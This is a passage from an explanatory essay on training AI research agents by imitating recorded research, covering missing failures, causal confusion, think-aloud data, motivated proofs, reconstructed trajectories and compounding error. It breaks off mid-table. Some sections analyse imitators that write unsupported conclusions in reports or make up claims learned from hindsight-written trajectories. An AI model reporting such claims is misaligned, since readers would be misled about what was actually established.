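A compromise is to train on all the data first and then on the best of it. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), on learning the computer game StarCraft II from recorded human matches, reports that filtering hurt generalization because it left fewer games to learn from. Training on every game and then fine-tuning on the top players' games generalized better than training on either set alone. A developer could do the same with research trajectories, training on all of them and then on the strongest, provided the weak ones were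 recorded.

### Getting the failures back

The most direct remedy is to log failures when they happen. In Chemistry World's *Yield-predicting AI needs chemists to stop ignoring failed experiments*, a team of chemists asks colleagues to publish their worst results along with their best. This depends on people doing extra work for little credit. Automatic recording depends less on goodwill. Schrier and Norquist have built a platform for this, ESCALATE, which captures detailed descriptions of experiments, including those robots perform.

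When no log exists, researchers can sometimes recreate one. In *Capturing chemical intuition in synthesis of metal-organic frameworks*, Moosavi, Chidambaram and colleagues (2019) reconstructed a typical series of failed and partly failed experiments from a successful search for the best way to make a porous material. They used this series to estimate the unwritten guidelines that chemists follow. This is probably too expensive to do for more than a few projects.

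Failures also need outcome labels, because plain behavior cloning treats every recorded action as one to copy. Adding both methods' failures to the data would restore the researchers' 50%, but without labels the imitator would not learn which attempts had worked. With labels, a developer can train the model on both successful and failed trajectories, then use the success label to request successful ones. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) describes another approach, in which developers pair successful and failed trajectories so that the model learns from the contrast.

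A label of "failed" can be misleading if it doesn't include the reason. Mitchell (2014), a psychologist, wrote that his first explanation for any failed effect has always been that "I mucked something up along the way". In chemistry, Toniato and colleagues note that the literature often leaves unclear whether the ingredients in a failed reaction did nothing or turned into something unexpected. If dropout failed in the leaf project because of a typing error in the code, an imitator should learn to check the code, not to avoid dropout. A useful label would therefore distinguish between ideas that the researcher tested properly, broken experiments, and work that ended because the money ran out.

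Developers can also relabel a failure as a success at something else. Ding (2026) points out in *AgentHER* that an agent that fails at one goal has often shown how to reach another. For example, an agent that was supposed to buy the cheapest laptop but bought the lightest has shown how to buy the lightest. Ding uses a language model to find such goals, and human raters judged 97.1% of the new labels correct on a set of web-browsing tasks. Processing 3,000 trajectories cost $2.98. The failed dropout experiment could similarly become an example of testing whether dropout helps.

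However, even with correct labels, existing methods that label experience with the outcome achieved and then imitate it do not necessarily improve the policy, as *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* proves. A simple modification to these methods guarantees improvement.

Preregistration addresses selection at the publishing stage. Researchers file their question and planned analysis before they see any results, so others can later count the studies that never produced a paper. In a stronger version, which *How scientists fool themselves* mentions among several ways to reduce bias, a journal accepts the paper before the study begins, so the result can't affect whether the study is published. But a registration doesn't include the decisions researchers make when something unexpected happens. The public issues that Marin's researchers can open before each experiment are closer to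 what an imitator needs, because they cover individual steps and can include the outcome.

The last remedy, reweighting, changes how much each example counts in training. To undo selection, the developer divides each example's weight by its chance of having been recorded. For the two methods, each risky success would get a weight of 10 and each safe success a weight of 1.67. The 10 risky and 60 safe successes would then have equal total weight, and the imitator would choose each method half the time, as the researchers did. But the developer has to know the success rates, which are hard to estimate without a record of the failures. A few examples with large weights can also dominate the training.

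Reweighting can also aim for a better policy than the researchers' own. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that a model trained without failures, and with each remaining trajectory weighted by its reward, learns to copy the original policy multiplied by the reward. If a risky success is worth 20 safe ones and the developer weights it accordingly, the imitator chooses the risky method 77% of the time. The average value of a project rises to 1.68, compared with 1.30 for the researchers and 0.80 for an imitator that weights all successes equally. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes advantage-weighted behavior cloning, which does this for single actions. It multiplies each action's loss term by an estimate of how much better that action was than the alternatives.

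Weighting training examples by their value requires someone to judge what a result or an action was worth, which imitation was supposed to make unnecessary. It also can't restore an action that never appears in the data, because there is no example to weight. To teach an imitator when to stop, a developer needs records of failed projects that researchers kept from the first day.

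## What if the reasons for a decision were never written down?

Even a log that covers a whole project, failures included, can leave out why the researchers did what they did. A researcher might choose the next step after glancing at a plot and closing it without saving it, or after hearing from a colleague over lunch that somebody replaced a camera in March. They might also avoid an idea because something similar went wrong three projects ago. The log shows what they did next but leaves out this unrecorded reasoning.

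Behavior cloning doesn't require recorded reasons, but if the history omits what prompted an action, the model will learn to predict the action from whatever else in the history helps. It may then associate the action with something that merely accompanied it, or act as if it had information that only the researcher had.

### Acting on the wrong cue

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the first fault with two neural networks that learn to drive by copying a person. One network's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other's input is the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks predict the driver's actions well, but the first drives badly on the road because it has learned to brake only when the light is already on. It treats an effect of braking as its cause, a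 fault known as causal confusion.

De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced this problem in simulated control tasks and video games by showing the imitator the demonstrator's previous action. In the game Pong, they displayed that action as a number on the screen. Across the tasks, imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as those without it, or never caught up. In Pong, the imitator with the extra information was better at predicting the demonstrator's actions in demonstrations outside the training data, but it scored fewer points when it played.

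They also cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which two models were identical except that only one was given the car's past path.

| Model's input | Perplexity on unseen demonstrations | Distance driven | Human interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely, so that difference is uncertain. But the model with the lower (better) perplexity covered only about half the distance, so a developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the wrong model.

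The same thing can happen with a research log. Suppose researchers repeat an experiment with five random seeds (different random starting points) whenever a plot shows two methods too close to separate. The log omits the plot but includes the command that drew it. An imitator could learn to run five seeds after every plotting command. It would waste computing time repeating experiments with an obvious winner, and skip the repeats when it had compared the methods in a table. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help, because the log leaves out the real cause of the repeats, whereas the driving network's input included the road.

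The previous action is a strong cue to the next one in research too, because researchers often work on one component for several decisions in a row. The most successful skill in Gong and colleagues' experiment relied partly on this pattern. That is a reasonable way to predict what researchers will do, but an agent that always followed the pattern could keep adjusting the same component indefinitely, because ResearchTrails omits the disappointing results that made the researchers stop.

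De Haan and colleagues propose a two-stage remedy. They first train a single policy that can work with any subset of the inputs, for example with or without the brake light. They then look for the right subset, either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by letting the candidate policies act and comparing their rewards. Both methods are practical in a video game, but in research the first requires a researcher willing to answer questions, and the second requires repeated projects and a score for each.

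*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that de Haan and colleagues confuse causality with covariate shift, a change in the situations a model encounters after training. An imitator that relies on its past actions enters a loop in which each action makes the next one more likely and takes it further from the recorded situations. The paper proposes measuring this shift and correcting for it, without searching for causes. The two accounts may be nearly equivalent for the brake light, but correcting for covariate shift can't restore a plot that was never in the log.

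A short statement of the reason for a decision can distinguish that reason from details that were present by coincidence. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl, although the person knows that only the cup matters. If the demonstrations included the sentence "I'm reaching for the cup", the developer could train the robot to attend to the cup. Similarly, the note "the curves are too close to call" would distinguish the reason for running five seeds from the command that happened to come before it.

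### Treating a guess as knowledge

The second fault arises when the demonstrator knows something that the imitator can't see. Ortega and colleagues (2021) analyze this fault in *Shaking the Foundations*, a DeepMind technical report, and call it a delusion. The imitator treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden fact, as if they had been chosen by a demonstrator who knew it.

Suppose the leaf project's model performs badly half the time because the photographs have wrong labels and half the time because the camera is faulty. In every recorded project, a technician tells the researcher which it is, but the log doesn't include the conversation. The researcher relabels the photographs if the labels are wrong or replaces the camera if it is faulty, then moves on without checking, because the technician already has.

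An imitator now starts a new project without a technician. It assigns each repair a probability of 0.5, which is correct given what it knows, and happens to choose relabeling. That choice becomes part of its history. In the training data, researchers relabeled only when the labels were wrong, so the imitator continues as though it had established this. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after a piece of evidence, shows the mistake:

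P(labels wrong | researcher relabels) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

P(labels wrong | imitator relabels) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

A researcher's decision to relabel reflects what the technician said, so it is conclusive evidence that the labels were wrong. The imitator chose at random, but behavior cloning trains it to continue as if its own decision were the same kind of evidence. More data of the same kind would only make it more confident. If the imitator is a language model, it may also write in its report that the labels were wrong.

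*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) points out that both faults can be explained by a hidden common cause. A hazard on the road makes the driver brake and also explains why the brake light is on. In the leaf project, the technician's remark explains both the choice of repair and the lack of checks afterwards.

Ortega and colleagues propose fixing this by training the imitator on what a knowledgeable expert would do after the imitator's own actions. In the example, an expert would see the imitator relabel the photographs when the camera was at fault, and tell it to examine the camera. After enough corrections like this, the imitator would learn that its own choice is not evidence about the cause. But this again requires an expert during training.

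Writing down the technician's remark would take less work. The imitator could then learn to relabel the data when somebody reports wrong labels. It would still need examples of researchers who checked the labels without being told they were wrong, or it would not learn what to do when there is no report.

### Knowledge that researchers can't put into words

Some reasons are missing because nobody could have written them down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that people can recognize a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how. Such knowledge is called tacit. Similarly, an experienced researcher may see at once from an error curve that something is wrong, without being able to say how they know.

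In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser recently developed in Canada. Detailed publications were available, but Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone. The teams that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. Even then, a team could follow everything it had learned and end up with a laser that didn't work.

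Collins explained in later work that the laser failed if one electrical lead was too long. Some early builders kept the lead short without realizing that this mattered, so they had no reason to mention it. A visitor who copied the layout of their apparatus could pick up the knowledge without either side noticing.

This is encouraging for imitation, because a model trained on detailed recordings of the construction might also learn to keep the lead short. But the recording has to include the lead's length, and a researcher who considered it unimportant would not have written it in a notebook. Imitation also works less well for tacit knowledge that affects only what a researcher notices, such as what makes an error curve look suspicious.

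### Asking researchers to think aloud

The obvious way to record reasons that people can express is to have them talk while they work. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether such think-aloud records can be trusted. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon made the standard defense, first in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report the thoughts they are currently attending to, and that saying these thoughts aloud doesn't change them.

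This defense depends on people reporting their thoughts as they occur, or immediately after a short task, before memory fades. It also depends on instructions that ask for whatever is going through the person's mind, not for an explanation of it. Putting an image into words may slow the person down, but explaining a choice requires new thinking, which can change what the person does next. People also can't report steps that have become automatic through practice, because those steps never enter attention. This is a serious limitation for recording experts, whose skill consists partly of such steps.

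Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had raised the main objection three years earlier, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They reviewed experiments in which people confidently gave wrong reasons for their own behavior. In one, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible cause for their behavior, much as an outside observer would, instead of remembering the real one.

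Ericsson and Simon replied that most of this evidence came from asking people afterwards why they had done something, a practice their own conditions rule out. The two positions are therefore compatible on when to trust a researcher's account of their thinking. A researcher who says "these two look like the same kind of mistake" while scrolling through photographs is probably reporting a real thought, but their answer a week later to "why did you look at the photographs?" may be a guess.

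A later meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants to test whether talking during a task changes performance. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on accuracy (a correlation of −0.03), whereas describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Both tended to make people slower.

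Psychologists want to observe normal thinking, so they regard an instruction that improves it as a flaw. A developer may choose to use such an instruction anyway, to record better decisions along with explanations that a model can learn from. But the data would then no longer show how researchers normally work, and some explanations might be wrong in the way Nisbett and Wilson described. The studies also mostly used short laboratory tasks, so they can't establish whether someone could keep talking through months of research, much of which happens in meetings or on the way home.

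### Learning from recorded thoughts

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, tried to buy data of this kind. Its Visible Thoughts Project asked writers to produce long text adventures and to include the narrator's thoughts behind each passage shown to the player. MIRI offered $200,000 in prizes for the first samples and another $1 million for producing them at scale. It hoped a model trained on these adventures would write out its own thoughts in a form people could inspect and change.

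The large dataset that MIRI had hoped for does not appear to have been published. The need for it became less obvious within about two months, when researchers at Google showed that large language models would write out intermediate steps after seeing a few examples. Developers now get such reasoning cheaply from models, and many agent-generated trajectories already include it, but it doesn't record how a researcher reasoned.

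Hu and Clune (2023) tested the underlying idea in *Thought Cloning*. Their agent has two parts. The upper part reads the history and writes a thought in ordinary language, and the lower part reads the history and the thought and chooses an action. Write cₜ for the demonstrator's thought at step t. Apart from a small term that encourages varied actions, training minimizes this loss:

L = − Σₜ [log π(aₜ | hₜ, cₜ) + α log π(cₜ | hₜ)]

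The first term is the behavior cloning loss with the thought added to the input. The second term trains the agent to produce the thought, and α sets its weight. In the leaf project, the imitator assigned a probability of only 0.10 to inspecting the misclassified photographs after dropout failed, for a loss of 2.30. If the record included the thought "the remaining errors may have a common cause", that probability might rise to 0.50, and the loss would fall to 0.69. The imitator would also have to learn when to produce this thought, which may be harder.

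Hu and Clune tried the method in BabyAI, a simulated world of rooms, doors and colored objects where an agent follows written instructions. Their agent, trained on a million demonstrations with thoughts, learned faster than one trained by behavior cloning and performed better at the end. Its advantage grew as the test tasks became less like the training tasks. An agent with the same two-part design but no training on the thoughts did worse, so the design alone doesn't explain the improvement.

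The thoughts in this experiment came from a computer program that solved the tasks. Hu and Clune translated its internal plan into sentences, such as an intention to open a particular door. The thoughts were therefore complete, in the right order, and determined the program's actions. A researcher's spoken thoughts don't reliably have any of these properties. The experiment is good evidence that accurate reasons help an imitator, especially in unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show how much of that benefit would remain if the reasons came from people.

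### Proofs that show where their ideas come from

Most research is already finished, so developers would also like to add the reasons afterwards. Mathematics is a good place to try this because everything a reader needs to judge a proof is on the page, but a proof can still be unsatisfying. The mathematician George Pólya wrote in 1949 that readers want to see both that each step is correct and how it advances the argument. Morris, in *Motivated Proofs*, adds that they also want to see where the step came from.

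In *Creating a database of motivated proofs* (September 2025), the mathematician Timothy Gowers announced a project to collect proofs that meet this last demand. He argues that AI for mathematics is held back more by the wrong kind of data than by a shortage of it. Published proofs often introduce an object without explanation and show only later that it has the required properties. Gowers calls such objects rabbits out of hats. According to him, a language model given a problem that is too hard for it will often imitate this style, and both the object it introduces and the argument that the object works will be wrong.

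A standard exercise shows the difference. The task is to prove that x² approaches 9 as x approaches 3, which means finding, for any allowed error ε, a distance δ such that x² is within ε of 9 whenever x is within δ of 3. A textbook proof might begin, "Let δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/7", and then verify that this works. The reader can check every line without learning why the proof uses 7.

A motivated version leaves δ undecided and starts work on the goal:

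1. The error is |x² − 9|, which factors into |x − 3| · |x + 3|.
2. The first factor is less than δ, so the second must not be too large.
3. If δ is at most 1, then x is below 4 and |x + 3| is below 7.
4. The error is then less than 7δ, so it is enough that δ is at most ε/7.

The value of δ now follows from the argument. In Gowers's terms, δ was a metavariable, a placeholder whose required properties the solver collects along the way. His structured motivated proofs consist entirely of standard moves like this one. Others include trying a special case, dropping a hypothesis to see whether it is needed, and bringing in a known theorem that obviously fits. His rule of thumb is that a theorem obviously fits if ChatGPT suggests it early on, given a prompt that doesn't reveal the answer.

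Contributors can't type mathematics into the interface they use to enter proofs. They can only select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. So someone who already knows that δ should be ε/7 still has to generate it with these actions.

Gowers considered asking mathematicians how they had found their proofs, but decided against it. One reason is that people can forget within seconds where an idea came from, as they forget a dream, which agrees with what the psychologists found. Another is that such accounts may describe the person more than the mathematical reasons that made the proof possible to find. His database will therefore contain routes to a proof that someone could have taken, whether or not the discoverer took them.

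The interface doesn't completely remove the advantage of already knowing the proof. If a proof takes ten moves and each menu has five options, there are about ten million possible sequences, and a contributor who knows the proof can pick the right one. Gowers had noticed a version of this problem in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (2022). If several known theorems would fit, a user who can choose among them can again rely on hidden knowledge, so he suggested numbering them at random without showing what they are. The user would then have to try them, as a mathematician who didn't know the answer would.

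Progress has been slower than planned. Gowers wanted an interface by the end of 2025 and about 1,000 proofs within two years of the announcement. The abstract of his March 31, 2026 talk, *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, describes a working prototype that is "very preliminary" and lacks many necessary features. So there is no evidence yet on whether motivated proofs improve a model.

The case for needing written reasons has also weakened. In 2025, Gowers expected that models trained on ordinary proofs would plateau and struggle with research-level problems. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), Gowers calls these results extraordinarily impressive and says he hadn't necessarily expected to see one of the problems solved in his lifetime.

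He still suspects that models lack a mathematician's "nose" for promising directions and compensate by trying far more of them. He still attributes this to training data that contain tidied proofs without the thinking behind them. But he also notes that human mathematicians learn little about research from each other's published work and develop a nose anyway, largely by doing mathematics. If so, practice may be more important than a database of good reasoning.

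### Reconstructing research from its result

Other teams have had language models write the missing research process for finished papers and proposals, producing what are called reconstructed trajectories. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) describes a dataset of 1,170 reconstructed trajectories. They cover the early part of research, from a broad question through searching and reading to an idea or a full proposal, and include no experiments. The median trajectory has 134 messages. Across the dataset, nearly 88% of the agent's 122,154 actions were finding or reading sources.

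Guo starts from the premise that many different routes can lead to the same proposal. A model that can see the proposal tends to write too direct a route, in which the first search already uses the name of the final method. IdeaTrail therefore divides the work between two models. The Generator sees only a general question and the trajectory so far, and writes the next steps. The Advisor sees the final proposal and checks each step, but doesn't write any.

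The Advisor checks trajectories against a list of terms and conclusions that may not appear before a certain stage. It also rejects a trajectory if the Generator invents evidence or a web address, ends up too far from the intended idea, or searches for a paper's full title before any search result has mentioned it. The search tools are supposed to return only material from before a cutoff date, so that later papers don't reveal the answer. Sometimes the Generator also receives a portrait of the original first author, based on their earlier papers.

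In 482 of the trajectories (41%), the Generator arrived at a useful idea that differed somewhat from the known proposal, and the pipeline stopped there instead of forcing the idea towards that proposal. The other 688 continued to a full proposal.

*Structure Liberates* (Mooney, Kim and colleagues, 2026) takes a less cautious approach and uses it as an experiment. Its dataset, SciSense, contains 120,000 trajectories in which a language model moves through eight stages, such as gathering sources, organizing them and forming a hypothesis. Half of the trajectories were written with knowledge of the ending and half without.

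| | Hindsight | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| What the writing model sees | Summaries of the cited papers and of the finished paper | Summaries of the cited papers |
| What it has to write | A route from the cited papers to the finished one | A new research direction |
| What the trained model sees | The cited papers | The cited papers |

Mooney and colleagues trained eight openly available models on each kind of trajectory. The Hindsight models produced more varied plans on all four measures of diversity, even though Foresight trajectories could go anywhere. An AI judge also scored the Hindsight models' plans 2.0% higher, a small difference but in the same direction for all eight models. On 100 trajectories, the judge had agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

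The team also gave plans from the 32-billion-parameter models to a coding agent, which wrote a program and a short paper from each. The Hindsight plans again led to the best results, though this test used only five sets of cited papers and another AI judge.

Their explanation is that every Hindsight trajectory leads to a different real paper, so the trained model learns from the variety of human research. One model generated all the Foresight trajectories, so they share its tendencies. This is plausible, but it means the benefit may come from where the trajectories end and not from the reasons along the way. The experiment didn't include a model trained on the endpoints alone, which would have separated the two effects.

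### Would the written reason have led to the decision?

The main objection to these reconstructions is that a writer who knows the outcome can invent a reason that would not have led to it. In the leaf project, the researcher inspected the misclassified photographs before knowing about the second camera. A model that knew the outcome might write, "Dropout barely helped, so the photographs may come from different cameras. I'll look at the errors." Nothing at that point suggested cameras rather than wrong labels, blurred images or a shortage of examples, though the reasoning sounds sensible. An imitator trained on this passage would learn to state a specific suspicion without evidence. This is the same delusion as before, except that the writer now has the hidden information.

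Mooney and colleagues give a clear example in SciSense, where they print parts of a Hindsight trajectory about recognizing facial features. The reason given for the choice of dataset is that it "ensures comparability with the 91.24% accuracy claim", and the limits on model size are attributed to "the paper's claims". Someone planning the research would not have had that paper to consult. The trained model never sees the finished paper either, so it can learn to imitate such a passage only by making up a claim. This may help explain why, when the 32-billion-parameter models' plans were evaluated, Foresight gained the most on how well a plan ties its statements to the cited papers.

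IdeaTrail's checks would probably catch an error this obvious. But a subtler form of hindsight can remain even if the Generator never sees the ending. Suppose the evidence at some point supports ten directions about equally, only one leads to the known proposal, and the Generator picks that one 10% of the time. If the Advisor sends back every other choice, the Generator will need ten attempts on average, and the finished trajectory will always contain the right choice. An imitator would then learn to choose, with near certainty, a direction that the evidence supported at only 10%, even though no sentence in the trajectory contains a forbidden term.

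Keeping trajectories that end in a different idea weakens this effect but doesn't remove it, because the pipeline still rejects ideas that are too far from the target. Guo acknowledges that the trajectories may be more coherent than real research and contain too little unsuccessful exploration. He also hasn't yet shown that training on them improves a research agent.

A developer could test a model's written reasons by having it justify, for each decision, both what the researchers did and a plausible alternative they did not choose. A second model, which isn't shown the outcome, would then read the history with each reason and judge how well the evidence supports it. If both kinds of reason are equally convincing, the first model can argue for either choice, and its reasons won't help an imitator learn which one to make. A few real think-aloud records would strengthen the test, because the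 developer could also compare the invented reasons with what researchers said at the time.

The objection probably matters most when the real reason depended on something outside the record. For the exercise about x², reasoning written afterwards is as good as the original, because every step follows from the problem itself. Much of programming is similar. A model can correctly infer from the leaf project's error curves that the researcher added dropout because the network was overfitting. But it cannot recover a colleague's remark that somebody had replaced a camera in March. It would be safer to mark that reason as unknown, since an imitator can learn more from a gap than from a convincing but false explanation.

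## What happens when the imitator has to work alone?

Even complete records in which researchers honestly explain their reasons cover only the situations those researchers got into, so an imitator working alone is still exposed to compounding error.

### How much a small error can cost

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classic bound on the errors an imitator makes when working alone in 2010. In this bound, T is the number of steps in a project, and ε is the imitator's average error rate per step, measured in situations the demonstrator encountered. Each wrong step counts as 1.

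1. Until its first mistake, the imitator is in the same kinds of situations as the demonstrator. Its chance of making that first mistake at step t is therefore at most εₜ, its error rate at that step.
2. In the worst case it never recovers, so the first mistake spoils up to T steps.
3. Adding up all the places where the first mistake could happen gives an expected cost of at most T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T).
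4. The error rates average ε, so they add up to εT, and the cost is at most εT².

Now suppose somebody has corrected the imitator in the situations it gets itself into, and its error rate there is also ε. Its expected number of mistakes is then only εT.

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, εT is 1 and εT² is 100, the latter meaning that every step goes wrong. Only an unusual imitator would reach 100, one that always got the first step wrong but made no other mistakes in the demonstrator's situations. Its average error rate would be 0.01, but its first mistake would ruin the whole project. The table also shows a less extreme case, in which the imitator is equally likely to make a mistake at any step but still never recovers.

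| Steps in the project | Corrected imitator (εT) | Even errors, no recovery | Worst case (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

These are pessimistic assumptions for research, where many mistakes are easy to undo. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and fix the program in the next step. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) accounts for this by bounding the corrected imitator's expected total cost by uεT, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always repair the damage within three steps, u is about 3, and so is the bound over 100 steps. But if the mistake is to overwrite the only copy of the data, u can be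 close to T, and the guarantee is no better than for behavior cloning.

### When the length of the project matters less

Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, behavior cloning can do much better on long tasks than many researchers had for years expected from the εT² bound. They analyzed whole trajectories instead of single steps. With n recorded trajectories, the chance that the imitator departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a project is at most about C/n, where C depends on how many different policies the model could have learned. If a project is worth at most R, the imitator loses at most about RC/n on average.

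The number of steps doesn't appear in this formula. If the chance of any departure is 5% and a project is worth at most 1, the imitator loses at most 0.05, whether the project has ten steps or a thousand. This is consistent with the older bound, which treats the error rate per step, ε, as given. A 5% chance of departing somewhere in 100 steps corresponds to an error rate of only about 0.0005 per step. Longer trajectories contain more examples of the same policy, so the error rate per step can fall as projects get longer.

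Research meets some of the conditions better than others.

| Condition | Does research meet it? |
|---|---|
| Training uses the logarithmic loss from the leaf example | Yes, this is standard for language models |
| The same model parameters govern every step | Yes |
| The total value of a project is limited, however long it is | Roughly, if what counts is the final result |
| The model is able to represent the demonstrator's policy | Doubtful, especially if the record omits what caused the decisions |
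| The demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation | No |

The last condition is the easiest to relax. If the demonstrator's choices vary, the loss still need not grow with the length of the project, provided the project's total value is limited. But in general the loss shrinks only with the square root of the number of recorded projects. Cutting it to a tenth could then take a hundred times as many projects instead of ten times as many, which would be hard to collect when records are scarce.

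If the model can't represent the demonstrator's policy, the length of the project can matter again, depending on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiments by giving the imitator the same kind of neural network as the demonstrator. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the imitator's loss did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task that required closing a series of open brackets in the right order, because longer series require a more complex policy. Research is probably more like the bracket task, since a longer project requires the researcher to keep track of more earlier results.

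The theory also implies that when one model governs every step, no method that consults the demonstrator during training can improve on behavior cloning for every possible set of policies. Consulting the demonstrator can still help a great deal in particular cases. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which the demonstrator's first action is very hard to predict, but the right response to a wrong first action is easy to learn. Behavior cloning has to learn to predict the first action, while an imitator that the demonstrator corrects during training can get it wrong and recover in the second step. In research, similarly, it may be hard to predict which model an experienced researcher will try first, but easy to learn when to drop a model that isn't working.

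### One wrong reading of a result

In the leaf project, suppose the imitator looks at the misclassified photographs and decides that blur caused the errors. The real cause is the color difference between the two cameras, but the second camera's photographs are also slightly less sharp. The imitator adds a sharpening filter, and validation accuracy rises from 72% to 73% by chance. The imitator then tries three strengths of the filter and starts to remove the blurriest photographs.

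Each of these steps is reasonable if blur is the problem. But the history now contains five steps about blur, and an imitator trained to continue histories is likely to propose a sixth. The results so far are all slightly encouraging, so the agent lacks the clear sign of error that a driver gets from leaving the road.

An experienced researcher might have compared the two cameras before accepting the theory about blur, so their records wouldn't show how to abandon it after five steps. Records contain experts' mistakes if nobody has removed them, but beginners make different ones, such as tuning a model on the test data. An expert who never does this leaves no example of noticing and fixing it.

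Ross and colleagues saw the same gap in two video games. In a racing game, a person demonstrated how to steer a kart around a floating track, and the imitator kept falling off. Recording more laps didn't help, because the laps were very similar and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck right against an obstacle and stayed there, because it had no example of how to get free.

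Language-model agents drift too. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared two imitators with their teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on ten software problems. They ran each model 50 times, converted the history at every turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured how far the imitators' histories were from the teacher's. The distance fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising slowly. The growing distance means the imitators were increasingly working in situations their training hadn't covered, although their histories weren't necessarily worse than the teacher's.

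### Asking a researcher what to do next

The standard remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works as follows:

1. Train an imitator on the demonstrator's trajectories, as in behavior cloning.
2. Let the imitator work on new tasks and save the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again.
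5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the version that does best on a separate test.

In the leaf project, the researcher would see the five steps about blur in the history and answer, "Check whether the errors come from one camera." The next imitator would then have an example of how to leave a dead end it had created itself.

In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled situations. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. The controller chose a steering angle five times a second, so a person working at the speed of the game could label 15 laps in about 50 minutes.

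If a researcher takes ten minutes to read the agent's history, look at its charts and decide what to do next, an hour yields six labels. At the $150 an hour assumed earlier, each label costs $25, compared with about $260 for a decision in a commissioned one-day task. The label is cheaper because the agent does the work between decisions. Fifteen rounds of 20 labels would take 50 hours and cost $7,500, plus the cost of the agent's computing time.

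That is affordable even for a university group, and the labels cover the situations where the imitator most needs help. But ten minutes may not be enough to understand a project that the researcher didn't run, and a researcher who misses the same clue as the imitator will confirm its mistake. Also, in the simplest version of DAgger, the imitator carries on with its own action, so nobody finds out whether the researcher's suggestion would have worked.

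Letting the expert take over and finish the task solves this last problem. Lauffer and colleagues did this with an AI teacher. The imitator started on a software bug, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the teacher took over without being told that another model had done the earlier work. In one run, the imitator failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found and fixed it. The team kept only runs whose final code passed the tests, and trained the imitator only on the teacher's part of each run.

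The team started with a 32-billion-parameter model that solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Training it on 3,000 complete teacher runs raised this to 36.0%. Replacing about a third of those runs with examples of recovery, for a total of 2,000 complete runs and 961 takeovers, raised it to 40.0%. Nearly all of this gain disappeared when the team also trained the model on the imitator's own part of the takeover runs, even though every run had ended in success. Training should therefore include the imitator's mistakes as context, but not as actions to imitate.

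Lauffer and colleagues suggest that their method could be extended to human experts. For research this would take a lot of expert time, because a researcher who takes over in week two of a three-month project has to do most of the project. Asking experts for single decisions takes much less of their time, so a developer might reserve takeovers for tasks that an expert can finish within a day.

### Trying what the demonstrator didn't do

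An agent can also learn by trying actions the expert didn't take, without an expert to correct it. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary demonstrations. At each recorded step, the agent proposes several alternatives to the demonstrator's action, carries them out and records what happens next. The team tested two ways of using these results, which don't need to be scored.

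One method is to train the model to predict the result of each action, then apply behavior cloning as usual. An agent that has learned which actions lead to error messages is less likely to get stuck when it causes one. The other is to show the model the results of both the demonstrator's action and an alternative, ask it to explain why the demonstrator's was better, and then train it on the explanation together with the demonstrator's action.

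Both methods beat behavior cloning on all eight benchmarks for each of three small models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, completed on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Behavior cloning | With predicted results | With explanations |
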